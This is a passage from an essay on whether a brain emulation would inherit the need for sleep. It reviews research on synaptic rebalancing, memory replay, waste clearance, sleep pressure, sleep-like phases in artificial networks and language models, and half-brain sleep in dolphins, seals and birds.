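Researchers can also study the effects of being awake by measuring how brain activity spreads. The branching ratio is the average number of further activations that each activation causes. Activity dies out if the ratio is below 1 and grows until something stops it if the ratio is above 1. A network with a ratio close to 1 is near its critical point, where signals can travel far without running out of control. Many researchers think the brain processes information best near this point.

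In 2024, Keith Hengen, Ralf Wessel and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis reported that rats' brains drifted away from the critical point during waking and returned to it during sleep. In a May 2026 study, *Inhibitory Decay and Supercritical Brain Dynamics During Sleep Deprivation*, researchers scanned 26 people seven times over 36 hours awake. The participants' branching ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.08. This difference compounds with each step. After ten steps, 100 activations would shrink to about 82 at the first ratio and grow to about 216 at the second. The researchers reproduced the drift in a computer model by weakening inhibition, the signals neurons use to quieten one another.

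Stronger excitatory synapses could cause a drift in the same direction, so the result fits synaptic homeostasis without proving it. It is also unclear how literally to take the ratio, because the blood-oxygen signal changes far more slowly than neurons fire. *Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant* describes recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface in which brain activity was below the critical point during waking and closer to it during deep sleep. Those recordings also failed a stricter test for criticality. In the 2026 study, the drift was related to how sleepy people felt but only weakly to their lapses on the vigilance test. An operator could easily calculate an emulation's branching ratio from the simulation, but on this evidence the ratio would be a poor measure of how well the emulation was working.

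### Dreaming to forget

In a third group of theories, sleep protects the brain from learning too much from particular experiences. In 1983, Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed that people dream to forget. They argued that a network that stores many overlapping memories also acquires unwanted patterns, such as blends of several memories. In their account, random signals from the brainstem excite these patterns during REM sleep, and the brain weakens the connections that support them.

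John Hopfield and two colleagues tested a similar process the same year in a simple model of memory called a Hopfield network. Each unit in the network has a state of either +1 or −1. Storing a memory strengthens connections between units that share a state and weakens the others. Given part of a memory, the network settles into the nearest stable state, as a ball rolls into the nearest hollow. If the network holds too many memories, it also acquires stable states that match none of them.

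For unlearning, the network starts from a random state, settles wherever it settles, and then changes each connection by

ΔJij = −ε · si · sj,

where ε is a small number. This is the storage rule in reverse. It makes the hollow that the network has just fallen into shallower. In a network of N units, each round of unlearning raises the floor of a hollow by

ΔE = ε · (N²m² − N) / 2,

where m measures how closely the hollow matches the state that the network settled into, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

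A network of 100 units might settle into a false blend of three unrelated memories. The blend agrees with each memory on about 75 units, so m is about 0.5 for each memory and 1 for the blend. Unlearning the blend once raises the floor of its hollow by 4,950ε, but raises the floor of each real memory's hollow by only about 1,200ε. Repeating this many times clears out false memories faster than real ones, and Hopfield's team found that it made real memories easier to retrieve. But the network sometimes settles into a real memory, and unlearning then weakens that memory, so too much unlearning erases everything.

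It is doubtful that REM sleep does anything like this. Jerome Siegel, a sleep researcher at UCLA, pointed out in 2001 that some antidepressants almost eliminate REM sleep for months without obvious damage to memory.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel updated the idea in 2021 with his overfitted brain hypothesis. An artificial network overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Engineers often prevent this by corrupting the examples or randomly switching off some of the units during training. Hoel suggested that dreams do the same for people. Dreams are sparse, strange and only loosely based on real events, which would make them better at preventing overfitting than at rehearsing those events. He also proposed that artificial dreams, in virtual reality for example, might make up for some lost sleep.

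If Hoel is right, losing dreams should harm people's ability to generalise more than their memory for exact details. Some relevant experiments use lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", after which people often remember seeing "sleep", even though it wasn't on the list. Newbury and colleagues cite experiments in which sleep made this mistake more common when people had to recall the words unaided, which could happen if sleep extracts the general theme. But in other experiments, where people only had to recognise the words, they made fewer of these mistakes after sleep. Neither result shows that dreams are responsible.

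An emulation that spent subjective years on similar problems in a dull virtual room could plausibly overfit, but variety in its waking life might help as much as dreams would.

### Artificial networks that sleep

Yijing Watkins and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory found by accident that artificial neural networks can need something like sleep. In work published in 2020, they trained spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do, to recognise features in images without labelled examples. After long periods of learning, the networks became unstable, and units began to fire regardless of the input. As a last resort, the team tried several kinds of random noise. Noise that rose and fell in slow waves, loosely like slow-wave sleep, kept the networks stable.

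Other early work dealt with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. In 2020, Oscar González, Maxim Bazhenov and colleagues built a model of the thalamus and cortex and taught it two sequences that made conflicting demands on the same synapses. Learning the second sequence damaged the memory of the first, but a sleep phase let the model replay and keep both. In 2022, Timothy Tadros, Bazhenov and colleagues gave image-recognition networks a similar sleep phase, with random input and no access to the old training images. This reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it.

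Researchers have since turned to language models. These hold recent text in a temporary store, the context window, and long-term knowledge in their weights. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so a model loses what it picked up in a conversation when the conversation ends. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026; first version September 2025) describes an attempt to move some of this knowledge into the weights. In a consolidation stage, the model transfers knowledge from parts that change quickly to parts that change slowly, where newly activated weights make room for it. In a "dreaming" stage, it writes practice material about what it has just learned and trains on it.

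In one test, models answered questions about a passage they could not see. The original model, which had never studied the passage, answered 31.9% correctly, and ordinary training on the passage raised this only to 33.4%. The best sleep design scored 48.9%, but only 35.7% without dreaming, so most of the gain on this task came from dreaming, in which the model practices on material it has written itself. An earlier method called SEAL, which also has models write their own training material, scored 46.7% without this sleep design.

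In another test, the models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang one after the other. A model that relied on its context window lost most of what it had gained, but one with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. This test is closer to the problem that consolidation is supposed to solve in the brain.

Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, use "sleep" for a different process. When the context window fills up, their model stops taking input, goes over the same text several times, updates a small set of fast-changing weights, and then clears the window. On arithmetic problems with six steps, one of their models answered 41.9% correctly after one pass and 61.5% after four. Easier problems benefited less in this test.

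Lee and colleagues gave their model no extra computation while it was answering, to keep answers quick. The sleep phase helped because it was the only time the model could process the text further. A model allowed extra computation while answering might need the sleep phase much less. The extra passes also slowed training, roughly in proportion to their number.

In some AI systems, "sleep" reorganises stored notes without changing the model. *Evolve* (2026) describes a small language model with a separate store of notes. Its sleep phase deletes expired notes, files new ones, and uses a larger model to merge those that overlap. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) trains a system to reorganise the notes that an AI agent has gathered from past tasks. The system's advantage over other methods was larger when notes kept accumulating and competing for the agent's attention than in a test with a fixed set of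 notes. Tidying may therefore matter more the longer a system has been running, and so more for an emulation than for a chatbot.

### Does learning have to stop?

Nothing in the mathematics of learning requires a network to go offline. Weight decay runs during training, and engineers can also mix old examples with new ones and add noise at every step. Even the brain does some of this work while awake. Rats replay routes when they pause during a run, and Behrouz and colleagues note that people consolidate some memories during quiet rest, and even while busy.

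There are still good reasons to stop. Replay uses many of the same neurons that perceive and act, so a brain replaying yesterday's events at full strength might confuse them with what is happening now. An offline brain can also review everything it knows. An earlier system from Behrouz's group consolidated memories continuously, without a sleep phase, but they argue that it only postponed forgetting because it strengthened whatever the model was using. A third reason is that incoming signals may themselves cause the imbalance. In the computer model described in *Emergent functions of noise-driven spontaneous activity*, outside stimuli pushed the network away from its critical point, and spontaneous activity brought it back. In that case, a quiet period might be enough, without the other parts of sleep.

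For an AI system that engineers design from scratch, sleep is one option among several, but an emulation inherits learning rules that evolved in brains that slept every night. If its synapses strengthen during waking, as a mouse's seem to, its operator can't remove sleep without another way to replay recent memories, weaken some synapses and protect others. Nobody yet knows how the brain chooses which synapses to weaken and which to protect. For now, sleep is the only method known to work on a human brain.

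An operator could test substitutes for sleep on copies started from the same saved state. After all the copies learned the same material, one would sleep normally, another would rest with no input, and a third would keep working while software scaled its synapses. The operator would then test them on that material, on skills learned long before the scan, and on how quickly they learned something new. The trial would have to last many subjective weeks, because one night's sleep makes so little difference to human memory that a bad substitute could easily pass a short test.

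## Which functions of sleep would an emulation inherit?

Researchers have proposed that, in addition to its work on memories, sleep clears waste from the brain, limits damage from the cells' own energy supply and gives neurons time to repair their DNA. These functions maintain cells and tissue, which an emulation doesn't have. However, the brain seems to track how long it has been awake partly through wear on its cells. An emulation that leaves out this wear might still need sleep but lose the signal that prompts it.

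We can sort the functions by asking whether a brain would still need them if its cells never wore out. Such a brain would not need waste removal or the protection that sleep gives the gut in flies, but it would still have to replay and store new memories. Some functions belong partly to each group. For example, weakening synapses during sleep saves energy and space, which an emulation could ignore, but an emulation would still need it to clear out noise.

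### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap sets out eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain. Level 1 reproduces only broad mental functions, and level 11 includes quantum interactions between molecules. The table shows the levels that matter most for sleep. Each level includes everything in the row above it. The last column is an inference from what each level contains.

| Level | What it adds | What it could contribute to sleep |
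|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | The firing of each neuron and the changing state of its synapses | Rhythms that come from wiring, drift in synaptic strength |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, voltages | Slow waves that depend on the electrical properties of cells |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules | Adenosine and cellular fuel |
| 7. Proteome | Amounts of each protein, activity of genes | Numbers of adenosine receptors |
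| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins join and what state they are in | Chemical tags on synaptic proteins |

In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants thought an emulation would need a level from 4 to 6. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, some experts think reconstructing a brain neuron by neuron may be enough, while others think an emulation may need individual molecules and their shapes. Neuromodulation, which current models largely omit, is a particular problem because researchers can track the chemicals involved in only a few places at once. Wiring maps show little of this chemistry, so modellers might have to fill it in from general knowledge of human cells, even if the wiring came from one person.

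In what follows, "coarse" means levels 4 and 5, and "fine" means level 6 and beyond.

### Does sleep wash the brain?

Cerebrospinal fluid, the clear liquid around the brain, enters the tissue along arteries and mixes with the fluid between cells. According to Alzforum, Maiken Nedergaard of the University of Rochester proposed the glymphatic hypothesis, which holds that this flow carries waste away, twelve years before the latest dispute.

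The best-known evidence that clearing waste from the brain depends on sleep is a 2013 experiment by Lulu Xie, Nedergaard and others, which Science in the Classroom's *Deep clean your brain in one easy step* reproduces with explanatory notes. The spaces between cells took up about 23% of the cortex in sleeping mice and 14% in waking mice. Dye placed in the cerebrospinal fluid also spread much further into sleeping brains. When the team injected the cortex with radioactively labelled amyloid-β, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, sleeping mice cleared it twice as fast.

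Miao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain clearance is reduced during sleep and anesthesia*, reached the opposite conclusion. They argue that dye in the cerebrospinal fluid is a poor test, because it enters and leaves the tissue at the same time. Suppose dye flows into a piece of tissue at rate J, and a fraction r of what is there leaves each hour. The amount of dye, c, then changes according to

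dc/dt = J − r · c,

and settles at J/r. If sleep doubles the amount of dye in the tissue, it may have doubled the inflow or halved the rate of removal. Halving the removal rate would mean that sleep makes clearance worse.

To avoid this ambiguity, Miao and colleagues injected a small-molecule dye deep in the brain and measured how much reached the frontal cortex. They calculated how much would have arrived if none had escaped, and counted the shortfall as clearance. Clearance was 70–80% in mice given salt water instead of an anaesthetic, and lower under each of three anaesthetics. It was also lower in sleeping mice than in mice kept awake.

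Their objection doesn't apply to Xie's amyloid result, because that protein started out inside the cortex. Both results could be correct, but for different substances. Amyloid-β is several times heavier than the dye, and the brain also removes it through dedicated receptors in blood vessel walls. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that larger molecules may behave differently, and they tested only male mice.

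A preprint, *Glymphatic clearance is enhanced during sleep* (2024), used three imaging methods and again found faster clearance during sleep. It reports that less tracer enters waking brains, so comparisons have to adjust for the dose. Franks and Wisden (2025) answered another critique of their work with Miao in *Reply to: A curious concept of CNS clearance*. In *Norepinephrine-mediated slow vasomotion drives glymphatic clearance during sleep* (2025), Natalie Hauglund and colleagues proposed that blood vessels act as a pump. In sleeping mice, noradrenaline (norepinephrine) slowly rises and falls, making blood vessels narrow and widen, which drives fluid into the brain. The sleeping pill zolpidem suppressed both the noradrenaline rhythm and the flow.

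In people, the most direct test follows a tracer injected into the cerebrospinal fluid. *Human brain solute transport quantified by glymphatic MRI-informed biophysics* analyses 24 people, seven of whom stayed awake for the first 24 hours. Both groups had similar amounts of tracer in the brain over the first six hours. After 48 hours, the sleep-deprived group had about 54% more tracer left, which suggests slower removal rather than faster entry. With only seven sleep-deprived people, the difference barely reached statistical significance.

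Wrzesień, Pobozy and colleagues (2026), in *Modifiable glymphatic-related brain clearance physiology in humans*, also describe a crossover experiment with 39 participants, whose blood contained more of the Alzheimer's-linked proteins amyloid-β and tau after a normal night's sleep than after a night awake. This is consistent with sleep moving the proteins out of the brain, but blood levels also depend on how fast the body makes and breaks them down. In a small pilot study cited in *Alzheimer's disease as a multilevel pathological network*, sleep loss seemed to raise amyloid production without changing how quickly the brain cleared it.

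Sleep probably helps clear some substances from the human brain, though how much is uncertain. This hardly matters for an emulation, because simulated neurons make no amyloid unless somebody programs them to, and an engineer could delete any they made.

An emulation can do without the fluid flow that washes the brain during sleep, but an engineer should be careful about discarding everything involved in it, because some of it also affects signalling in ways that may matter to the emulation. The noradrenaline rhythm that drives the flow also reaches neurons, and in mice a fall in noradrenaline lets Homer1a into synapses, where it weakens them. Xie's team also noted that narrower gaps between cells probably change how neurotransmitters such as glutamate spread.

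### Electrons and sleep pressure

Mitochondria supply most of a neuron's energy. They pass electrons from food along a chain of proteins to oxygen, which powers the production of ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. When a cell has plenty of ATP, electrons back up along the chain. Some leak early and react with oxygen, forming the same kind of damaging molecules that accumulate in the guts of sleepless flies.

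Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep*, argue that this leak helps cause sleep pressure in fruit flies. They compared gene activity in single brain cells from rested flies and flies kept awake for 12 hours. In about two dozen neurons that make the fly sleep, sleep loss changed the activity of 122 genes. Nearly all the genes that became more active help mitochondria produce energy. The other brain cells, as a group, did not show this change.

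These neurons are unusual because they are less active while the fly is awake. The fly is eating, so electrons keep arriving, but the neurons use little ATP and the leak grows. The leaked electrons lead to damage to the fats in the cell membrane. Products of the damaged fats then act on a potassium channel, making the neurons fire more readily, and their firing promotes sleep.

The experimenters manipulated the leak to test whether it causes sleep or merely accompanies it. Adding a sea squirt enzyme that gave the surplus electrons a harmless way out reduced sleep pressure. Flies also slept less when their mitochondria wasted energy and so needed more electrons. The team then added a light-driven pump that powered ATP production without electrons from food. Switching on the light left more surplus electrons, and the flies slept more.

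This is strong evidence about one group of fly neurons, but it is unclear how far it extends. Altering how mitochondria split and fuse in the sleep-promoting neurons changed sleep, but doing the same in two other groups did not. *Neurobiology of mitochondrial dynamics in sleep* points out that one of those two groups contains both cells that promote sleep and cells that promote waking, so opposite effects may have cancelled out. *Reverse electron transfer at mitochondrial complex I restrains dopaminergic neuron activity*, a preprint by Rosa, Kim and colleagues (2026), links mitochondria to sleep in young flies through a different group, the dopamine neurons that keep a fly awake. The case for mammals is mostly indirect. Species that use more oxygen per gram of body weight tend to sleep longer, and people with mitochondrial diseases often feel overwhelmingly tired.

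If sleep exists to limit this damage, an emulation without mitochondria has one less reason to sleep. But Sarnataro and colleagues accept that sleep has probably acquired other functions since it evolved, including the rebalancing of synapses. The electron leak might now also control when the fly carries out those functions, in which case removing the leak would leave them undone.

### Breaks in DNA

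DNA damage presents a similar problem. In 2021 David Zada, Lior Appelbaum and colleagues reported that six hours of sleep was enough to reduce DNA damage in part of the zebrafish brain. Causing extra damage, by stimulating neurons or with a chemical, made the fish sleep. Parp1, an enzyme that detects broken DNA, promoted sleep in fish and mice, and blocking it reduced repair during sleep.

An emulation stores its information in computer memory, so it has no DNA to break. But neurons also break their DNA during ordinary activity. In 2013 a team in San Francisco found that exploring a new place caused DNA breaks in the neurons of healthy mice, and that the neurons repaired most of them within a day. Work from Li-Huei Tsai's laboratory at MIT later suggested that some breaks help switch on genes that neurons use to respond to experience. A model of learning would need the effect of those genes,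 though it could switch them on without DNA breaks. Whether it also needs the sleep signal from Parp1 depends on what else that signal does.

### Adenosine and phosphorylation

Adenosine is the best-known chemical sign of time spent awake. In 1997 Tarja Porkka-Heiskanen and colleagues found that adenosine in cats' basal forebrain, a region that helps control waking, roughly doubled over six hours awake and fell slowly during sleep.

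However, adenosine can't account for all sleep pressure. In 2006 Carlos Blanco-Centurion and colleagues destroyed a group of basal forebrain neurons in rats. Adenosine there no longer rose when the rats stayed awake, but the rats still slept longer and more deeply afterwards. An emulation without adenosine might therefore still get sleepy if it included another mechanism that produces sleep pressure.

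Another candidate is phosphorylation, in which enzymes attach a phosphate group to a protein and change how it behaves. In 2016 Hiromasa Funato, Masashi Yanagisawa and colleagues described a strain of mutant mice, named Sleepy, that sleep much more than normal because of a change in one such enzyme, SIK3. A follow-up study compared these mice with sleep-deprived normal mice and identified 80 proteins whose phosphorylation changed with the need for sleep, most of which work at synapses. In 2019 another group found that keeping mice awake eliminated 98% of the daily rhythms in phosphorylation at synapses.

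Phosphorylation is especially hard to classify as upkeep or information processing. The phosphate tags may record how long the animal has been awake, but they also change how synapses work, so they may be part of the rebalancing itself. An engineer couldn't safely remove them without knowing whether they play that role.

### What each kind of emulation would keep

The table lists these functions and those from earlier sections. The last column rates the evidence that sleep, or sleepiness, works this way in living animals. Every row's prediction about emulations is an inference.

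| Function | Physical basis | Present in the emulation? | Likely effect of removing it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the gut | Cells outside the brain | At neither level, without a detailed body | None | Strong in flies, limited in mammals |
| Removing waste | Fluid moving between brain cells | At neither level, unless engineers add it | None from the missing flow itself | Disputed in mice, modest in people |
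| Limiting electron damage | Mitochondria in sleep-promoting neurons | Fine only | No damage, but possibly no signal to sleep | Strong in flies, indirect in people |
| Repairing DNA | DNA breaks and repair enzymes | Fine only | No damage, but possibly no signal to sleep | Moderate in fish, limited in mammals |
| Sensing time awake | Adenosine and its receptors | Fine only | Less sleepiness, and perhaps less effective sleep | Strong for causing sleepiness, weak as the only cause |
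| Tagging synaptic proteins | Phosphorylation | Only at about level 8 | Unclear, could disturb learning | Moderate in mice |
| Rebalancing synapses | Synapse size and receptors | Both, if synapses can learn | Gradual loss of the ability to learn | Moderate, with conflicting results |
| Replaying memories | Timed activity in hippocampus and cortex | Both, if the timing is accurate | Weaker long-term memory | Moderate, small effect after one night |
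| Softening bad memories | REM sleep with low noradrenaline | Only with neuromodulation | Bad experiences keep their force | Weak |

The functions that an emulation could most easily do without are mostly at the top of the table, along with several of the signals that the brain may use to time the others.

### Tired, or unable to tell

A detailed emulation that reproduces adenosine, its receptors and the chemical tags on synaptic proteins would tire much as the original brain did. Its operator would lose working time, but the sleepiness would at least serve as a warning, mainly during the first few days of sleep loss.

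A coarse emulation has no adenosine. Modellers would have to replace it with fixed values for properties such as how easily each neuron fires. If those values came from a well-rested volunteer, the neurons would stay as responsive as they were when measured, however long the emulation ran. Values from a tired volunteer could leave the emulation permanently drowsy.

An emulation's synapses would change, because it has to learn to do useful work. The 18% difference that de Vivo and colleagues found in mice means that synapses were about 22% larger after waking than after sleep. If every day added 22% and nothing reversed it, synapses would be four times their original size after a week, which takes ten minutes of outside time at k = 1,000. Real synapses would reach some limit well before that. But once most of an emulation's synapses had reached the limit, it could hardly strengthen any of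 them to store something new. It could still feel rested while its ability to learn declined.

An artificial sleep signal might not be enough for a coarse emulation. For example, a designer could calculate sleep pressure from the two-process model and make the emulation's neurons more sluggish as the pressure rises. That could make the emulation sleepy at the right time, but the sleep itself might not work. The results from the drugged zebrafish larvae suggest that the brain may need the chemistry of real tiredness both to bring on sleep and to make it effective.

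The Sleepy mice suggest that an animal can also be sleepy without needing sleep. A single mutation makes them sleep more, even when they haven't been awake longer. An emulation with a small error in the same pathway might spend hours asleep for no benefit.

The risk of feeling rested while learning fails varies among coarse emulations. If an emulation's synapses never change, they can't drift, but it can't learn either. If engineers replace the brain's learning rules with ones that keep synapses balanced at all times, the emulation might not need sleep to rebalance them, but it would no longer learn as its original did. The most worrying design copies the brain's learning rules but leaves out the accompanying chemistry. Levels 4 and 5 allow this combination, and both are within the range that most of the workshop participants favoured.

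### Testing an emulated fly

Researchers could look for this problem in an emulated animal long before anyone emulates a person. The fruit fly is the best candidate, because its wiring map is complete and much of its sleep circuit is known. The emulated fly would need working synaptic learning, which Eon's virtual fly largely lacks.

*A half-center oscillator regulates sleep pressure* (Hasenhuetl, Sarnataro and colleagues, 2026) studied the same sleep-promoting neurons as the mitochondrial work. The neurons on the left and right sides of the brain inhibit each other, so they take turns firing in bursts, about once every two seconds. Two published fly wiring maps contain the symmetrical connections this requires. The rhythm becomes stronger as the fly needs more sleep, because the neurons grow more excitable and some of their synapses weaken.

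A coarse emulation built from the map might therefore produce the rhythm, but it would have no mitochondria to strengthen it after a long day. Because the emulation could show the bursts without a working sleep system, the test has to check whether the rhythm responds to time awake.

In the experiment, researchers would start several copies of the fly from one saved state, keep some awake for a day or more of subjective time, and let the others sleep normally. They would then measure how much each copy slept when it had the chance, and how well it learned to avoid an odour paired with a shock. They would repeat the learning test after the copies had slept.

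| Does it sleep more after a long time awake? | Does learning decline, then recover with sleep? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It inherited both the need and the signal |
| No | Yes | It needs sleep but can't tell |
| Yes | No | It gets sleepy, but its learning doesn't depend on sleep |
| No | No | The test found no need for sleep |

A fly that needs sleep but can't sense that need may not fall asleep by itself, so the researchers would have to make it sleep. Hasenhuetl and colleagues did this in living flies by driving sleep-promoting neurons with half-second bursts of light pulses. Bursts every one or two seconds worked, but the same number of pulses spread evenly over time had little or no effect. Repeating these treatments in the emulation would also test whether its sleep circuit works like the real one, and the test would be stronger if the modellers had not used these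 results to build it. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that the field needs tests of whether an emulation responds correctly to a controlled disturbance, as well as whether it predicts ordinary activity.

Learning might also decline because of an error in the model that has nothing to do with sleep. If the copies that slept normally got worse just as quickly, this would be the likely explanation. If only the sleepless copies got worse, but forced sleep didn't help them, the model might lack the chemistry that makes sleep effective. The researchers could test this by adding adenosine, noradrenaline and the synaptic tags one at a time and seeing which made sleep restore learning.

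A good result in an emulated fly would not show that a human emulation could safely run without sleep. Flies have no hippocampus or cortex, and a day or two awake might be too short for slow damage to appear. A bad result would be more informative. If a coarsely emulated fly learned worse and worse but never slept more, nobody should trust a human emulation of the same design when it reports feeling rested.

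## Can a brain rest in parts while it keeps working?

Dolphins and some other animals can sleep with one half of the brain while the other half stays awake. An emulation that could do the same would never have to stop work completely. But human brains did not evolve to sleep this way, and a tired person tends to make mistakes when small parts of the brain fall asleep while the rest stays awake. An emulation could instead work in shifts with a copy of itself, though nobody knows how to merge what the two copies learn.

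### Half a brain at a time

In unihemispheric sleep, one hemisphere of the brain produces the slow waves of deep sleep while the other shows the fast, irregular activity of waking. The eye opposite the waking hemisphere usually stays open. Dolphins sleep this way. They have to surface to breathe, so they might drown if both hemispheres slept at once.

Some researchers have questioned whether slow waves in one half of a dolphin's brain count as sleep, since the dolphin can swim at the same time. *Is Sleep Essential?* replies that the thalamus also produces slow waves only on the sleeping side, and that metabolism drops on that side. Dolphins often swim in circles in this state, and a few brief reports found that they responded weakly or not at all to stimuli. A half-asleep dolphin can control its swimming, but it is probably less alert than a fully awake one.

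Each hemisphere also seems to need its own sleep. Rattenborg (2025), in *Functional implications of sleeping little in the wild*, describes an experiment that kept only one hemisphere of bottlenose dolphins out of deep sleep. The deprived hemisphere fell asleep more often, and afterwards it usually gained more deep sleep than the other. If half-brain sleep only saved energy, either hemisphere could have made up the loss.

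### Fifteen days on watch

In *Dolphins Can Maintain Vigilant Behavior through Echolocation for 15 Days without Interruption*, Branstetter, Finneran and colleagues (2012) tested how long dolphins could keep watch. Each dolphin lived in a floating pen with eight electronic stations around it. At random intervals of 2 to 30 minutes, one station began returning a fake echo of a distant object when the dolphin clicked. If the dolphin found the echo and pressed a paddle within two minutes, it got fish.

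Two dolphins did this day and night in three five-day sessions. The female detected 96% to 99.6% of the targets and the male 75% to 86%. The female then worked for 15 days with a nearly perfect score and no significant decline. The researchers had planned 30 days, but a winter storm ended the test.

The scores are impressive, but they come from two animals on a forgiving test. A dolphin could ignore its surroundings for a minute and still score a hit, whereas a person's response on the psychomotor vigilance test counts as a lapse after half a second. In the five-day sessions, both dolphins missed more targets, raised more false alarms and responded more slowly as the days went by, though the decline was smaller by the third session. Branstetter and colleagues made no brain recordings, so they could only suppose that half-brain sleep kept the dolphins going.

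### Seals that nearly give up REM sleep

Northern fur seals can sleep with one hemisphere or both, on land or at sea. Lyamin, Kosenko and colleagues (2018) recorded four young seals in a pool for *Fur Seals Suppress REM Sleep for Very Long Periods without Subsequent Rebound*. The seals had a dry platform for two days, then spent 10 to 14 days in the water without it. Their REM sleep fell from 80 minutes a day to 3, and none of them had any for at least the first three days in the water. Their slow-wave sleep also fell sharply on the first day but largely recovered after that, almost all of it in one hemisphere at a time.

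When the platform came back, the seals had only about 28 minutes of extra REM sleep on the first day, or 3% of what they had lost. Rats deprived of REM sleep had at least five times their usual amount on the first day of recovery. The seals also looked healthy and ate well, whereas REM deprivation eventually killed the rats. But Lyamin and colleagues did not examine the seals' health any further or test their memory, so they could have missed subtler harm.

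They suggest that the main job of REM sleep is to warm up a brainstem that has cooled while both hemispheres slept. If so, an emulation could drop REM sleep, because it has no temperature to restore. Rattenborg doubts this explanation. In mice and pigeons, periods of REM sleep usually end before the brain is back at its waking temperature, and cooling the brains of sleeping jackdaws by 2 °C did not change how many of these periods they had or how long they lasted. The seal findings are therefore weak grounds for removing REM sleep from a human emulation.

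### Forty minutes a day in the air

Great frigatebirds fly over the ocean for days or weeks and can't rest on the water. Rattenborg, Voirin and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence that birds sleep in mid-flight*, recorded the brain activity of 14 females on flights lasting up to ten days. The birds slept about 41 minutes a day in the air, compared with nearly 13 hours on land. Scientists had assumed that such birds get their normal sleep in the air, one hemisphere at a time.

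About 72% of the birds' slow-wave sleep in flight was deeper in one hemisphere than in the other, and they apparently kept the open eye facing the direction they were turning. During the rest of their slow-wave sleep, both hemispheres slept together, and the birds still stayed in the air. Even at night, while soaring or gliding, they were awake 80% of the time. They could have slept with one hemisphere far more than they did, so this kind of sleep probably didn't leave them alert enough.

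Libourel, Lee and colleagues (2023) found in *Nesting chinstrap penguins accrue large quantities of sleep through seconds-long microsleeps* that penguins guarding eggs instead nod off thousands of times a day, for a few seconds at a time. The table compares their total daily sleep with that of the frigatebirds and two other species that Rattenborg discusses.

| Animal | Situation | Sleep per day | Form of sleep |
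|---|---|---|---|
| Great frigatebird | Flying over the ocean for up to 10 days | 0.7 hours | Bouts of about 11 seconds, mostly deeper on one side |
| Pectoral sandpiper (some males) | Competing for mates for 19 days | 1.2 hours | Broken into short bouts |
| Northern elephant seal | At sea for several months | 2 hours | Both hemispheres together |
| Chinstrap penguin | Guarding eggs | 11.5–12 hours for each hemisphere | Over 10,000 bouts of about 4 seconds |

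### What short sleep costs these animals

Nobody knows how much worse these animals perform than they would with more sleep. Field researchers can see whether a bird finds food and raises chicks, but they haven't tested a frigatebird's reaction time in flight. The male sandpipers that slept least fathered the most young, which could mean that short sleep did them no harm or that the fittest males were best able to bear it. The Max Planck Institute's *Penguins nesting in a dangerous environment obtain large quantities of sleep* (2023) reports that the penguins bred successfully, but the researchers did not directly measure whether four seconds of sleep restores anything.

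Sleeping less may also do harm later in life. Rattenborg suggests that short sleepers might suffer brain degeneration earlier and die younger, but that short sleep could still persist through evolution if they left as many offspring as others. The frigatebirds seem to postpone some of their sleep. They slept more deeply on land than in the air, and most deeply soon after landing.

Successful breeding is too low a standard for an emulation doing safety work. A bird can raise a chick despite many small errors, but a single small error might matter in a review of a dangerous system.

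### Local sleep in a tired brain

*Local sleep in awake rats* (Vyazovskiy, Olcese and colleagues, 2011) showed that parts of an ordinary brain can also sleep while the rest is awake. The researchers kept 11 rats awake for four hours, at a time of day when rats normally sleep, by giving them new objects to explore. Groups of neurons in the cortex sometimes stopped firing for around 80 milliseconds, as they do in slow-wave sleep. These silences were 58% more common in the fourth hour than in the first. About four in five affected only one of the two recorded areas. Meanwhile the rats had their eyes open, responded to stimuli, and looked awake on an EEG.

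The rats also had to reach for sugar pellets. They succeeded in 42% of attempts when neurons in the frontal cortex had stayed active just before the reach, but in only 26% when those neurons had fallen silent. Silences in the parietal cortex, farther back in the brain, made no such difference, which suggests that the misses came from losing the neurons the task needed rather than from a general dip in alertness that also caused the silences. The recordings of these attempts came from only six rats.

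Something similar may happen in people. For *Selective neuronal lapses precede human cognitive lapses following sleep deprivation* (2017), Nir, Andrillon and colleagues recorded single neurons in 12 patients who already had electrodes in their brains because of severe epilepsy. The patients pressed buttons to show whether each picture was of a face. Before the patients' slowest responses, neurons that normally reacted to the picture fired 17% less and 27 milliseconds later than before their fastest responses. Neighbouring neurons that did not react to the picture were unaffected.

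Nir and colleagues recorded too few neurons at once to tell whether whole groups had fallen silent. Only four patients did the task after a full night awake, so most of the slow responses came from people who had not missed a night's sleep. The researchers leave open whether lapses after sleep loss have the same cause as ordinary ones.

Scalp recordings also provide evidence from healthy people. According to the review *Does the Mind Wander When the Brain Takes a Break?*, people respond more slowly and make more errors just after a local slow wave, and the kind of error depends on the region. In *Local Use-Dependent Sleep in Wakefulness Links Performance Errors to Learning*, people spent a long time without breaks learning to find their way around. Slow waves appeared in the brain regions they were using and were associated with mistakes. When people used the same regions just as intensively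 but had nothing to learn, neither their performance nor the amount of local sleep changed. Learning may therefore tire a region more than activity alone does. If so, an emulation doing original research would suffer from local sleep sooner than one doing routine checks.

An emulation could well inherit local sleep. *Sleepiness as a Local Phenomenon* notes that slow waves arise even in isolated slabs of cortex, brain slices and cell cultures, so groups of cortical neurons can produce them on their own. An emulation that reproduced the electrical properties of these cells, and how those properties change with use, might have local sleep even if engineers left out the brain's main sleep circuits.

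Local sleep, in which groups of neurons briefly go silent while a tired person is awake, is a poor model for working without a break. A dolphin can keep watching and steering with one hemisphere while the other rests. In a tired person, the silences come without warning and are most likely in the regions used hardest, and nobody has shown that they restore anything.

### Resting one hemisphere or region

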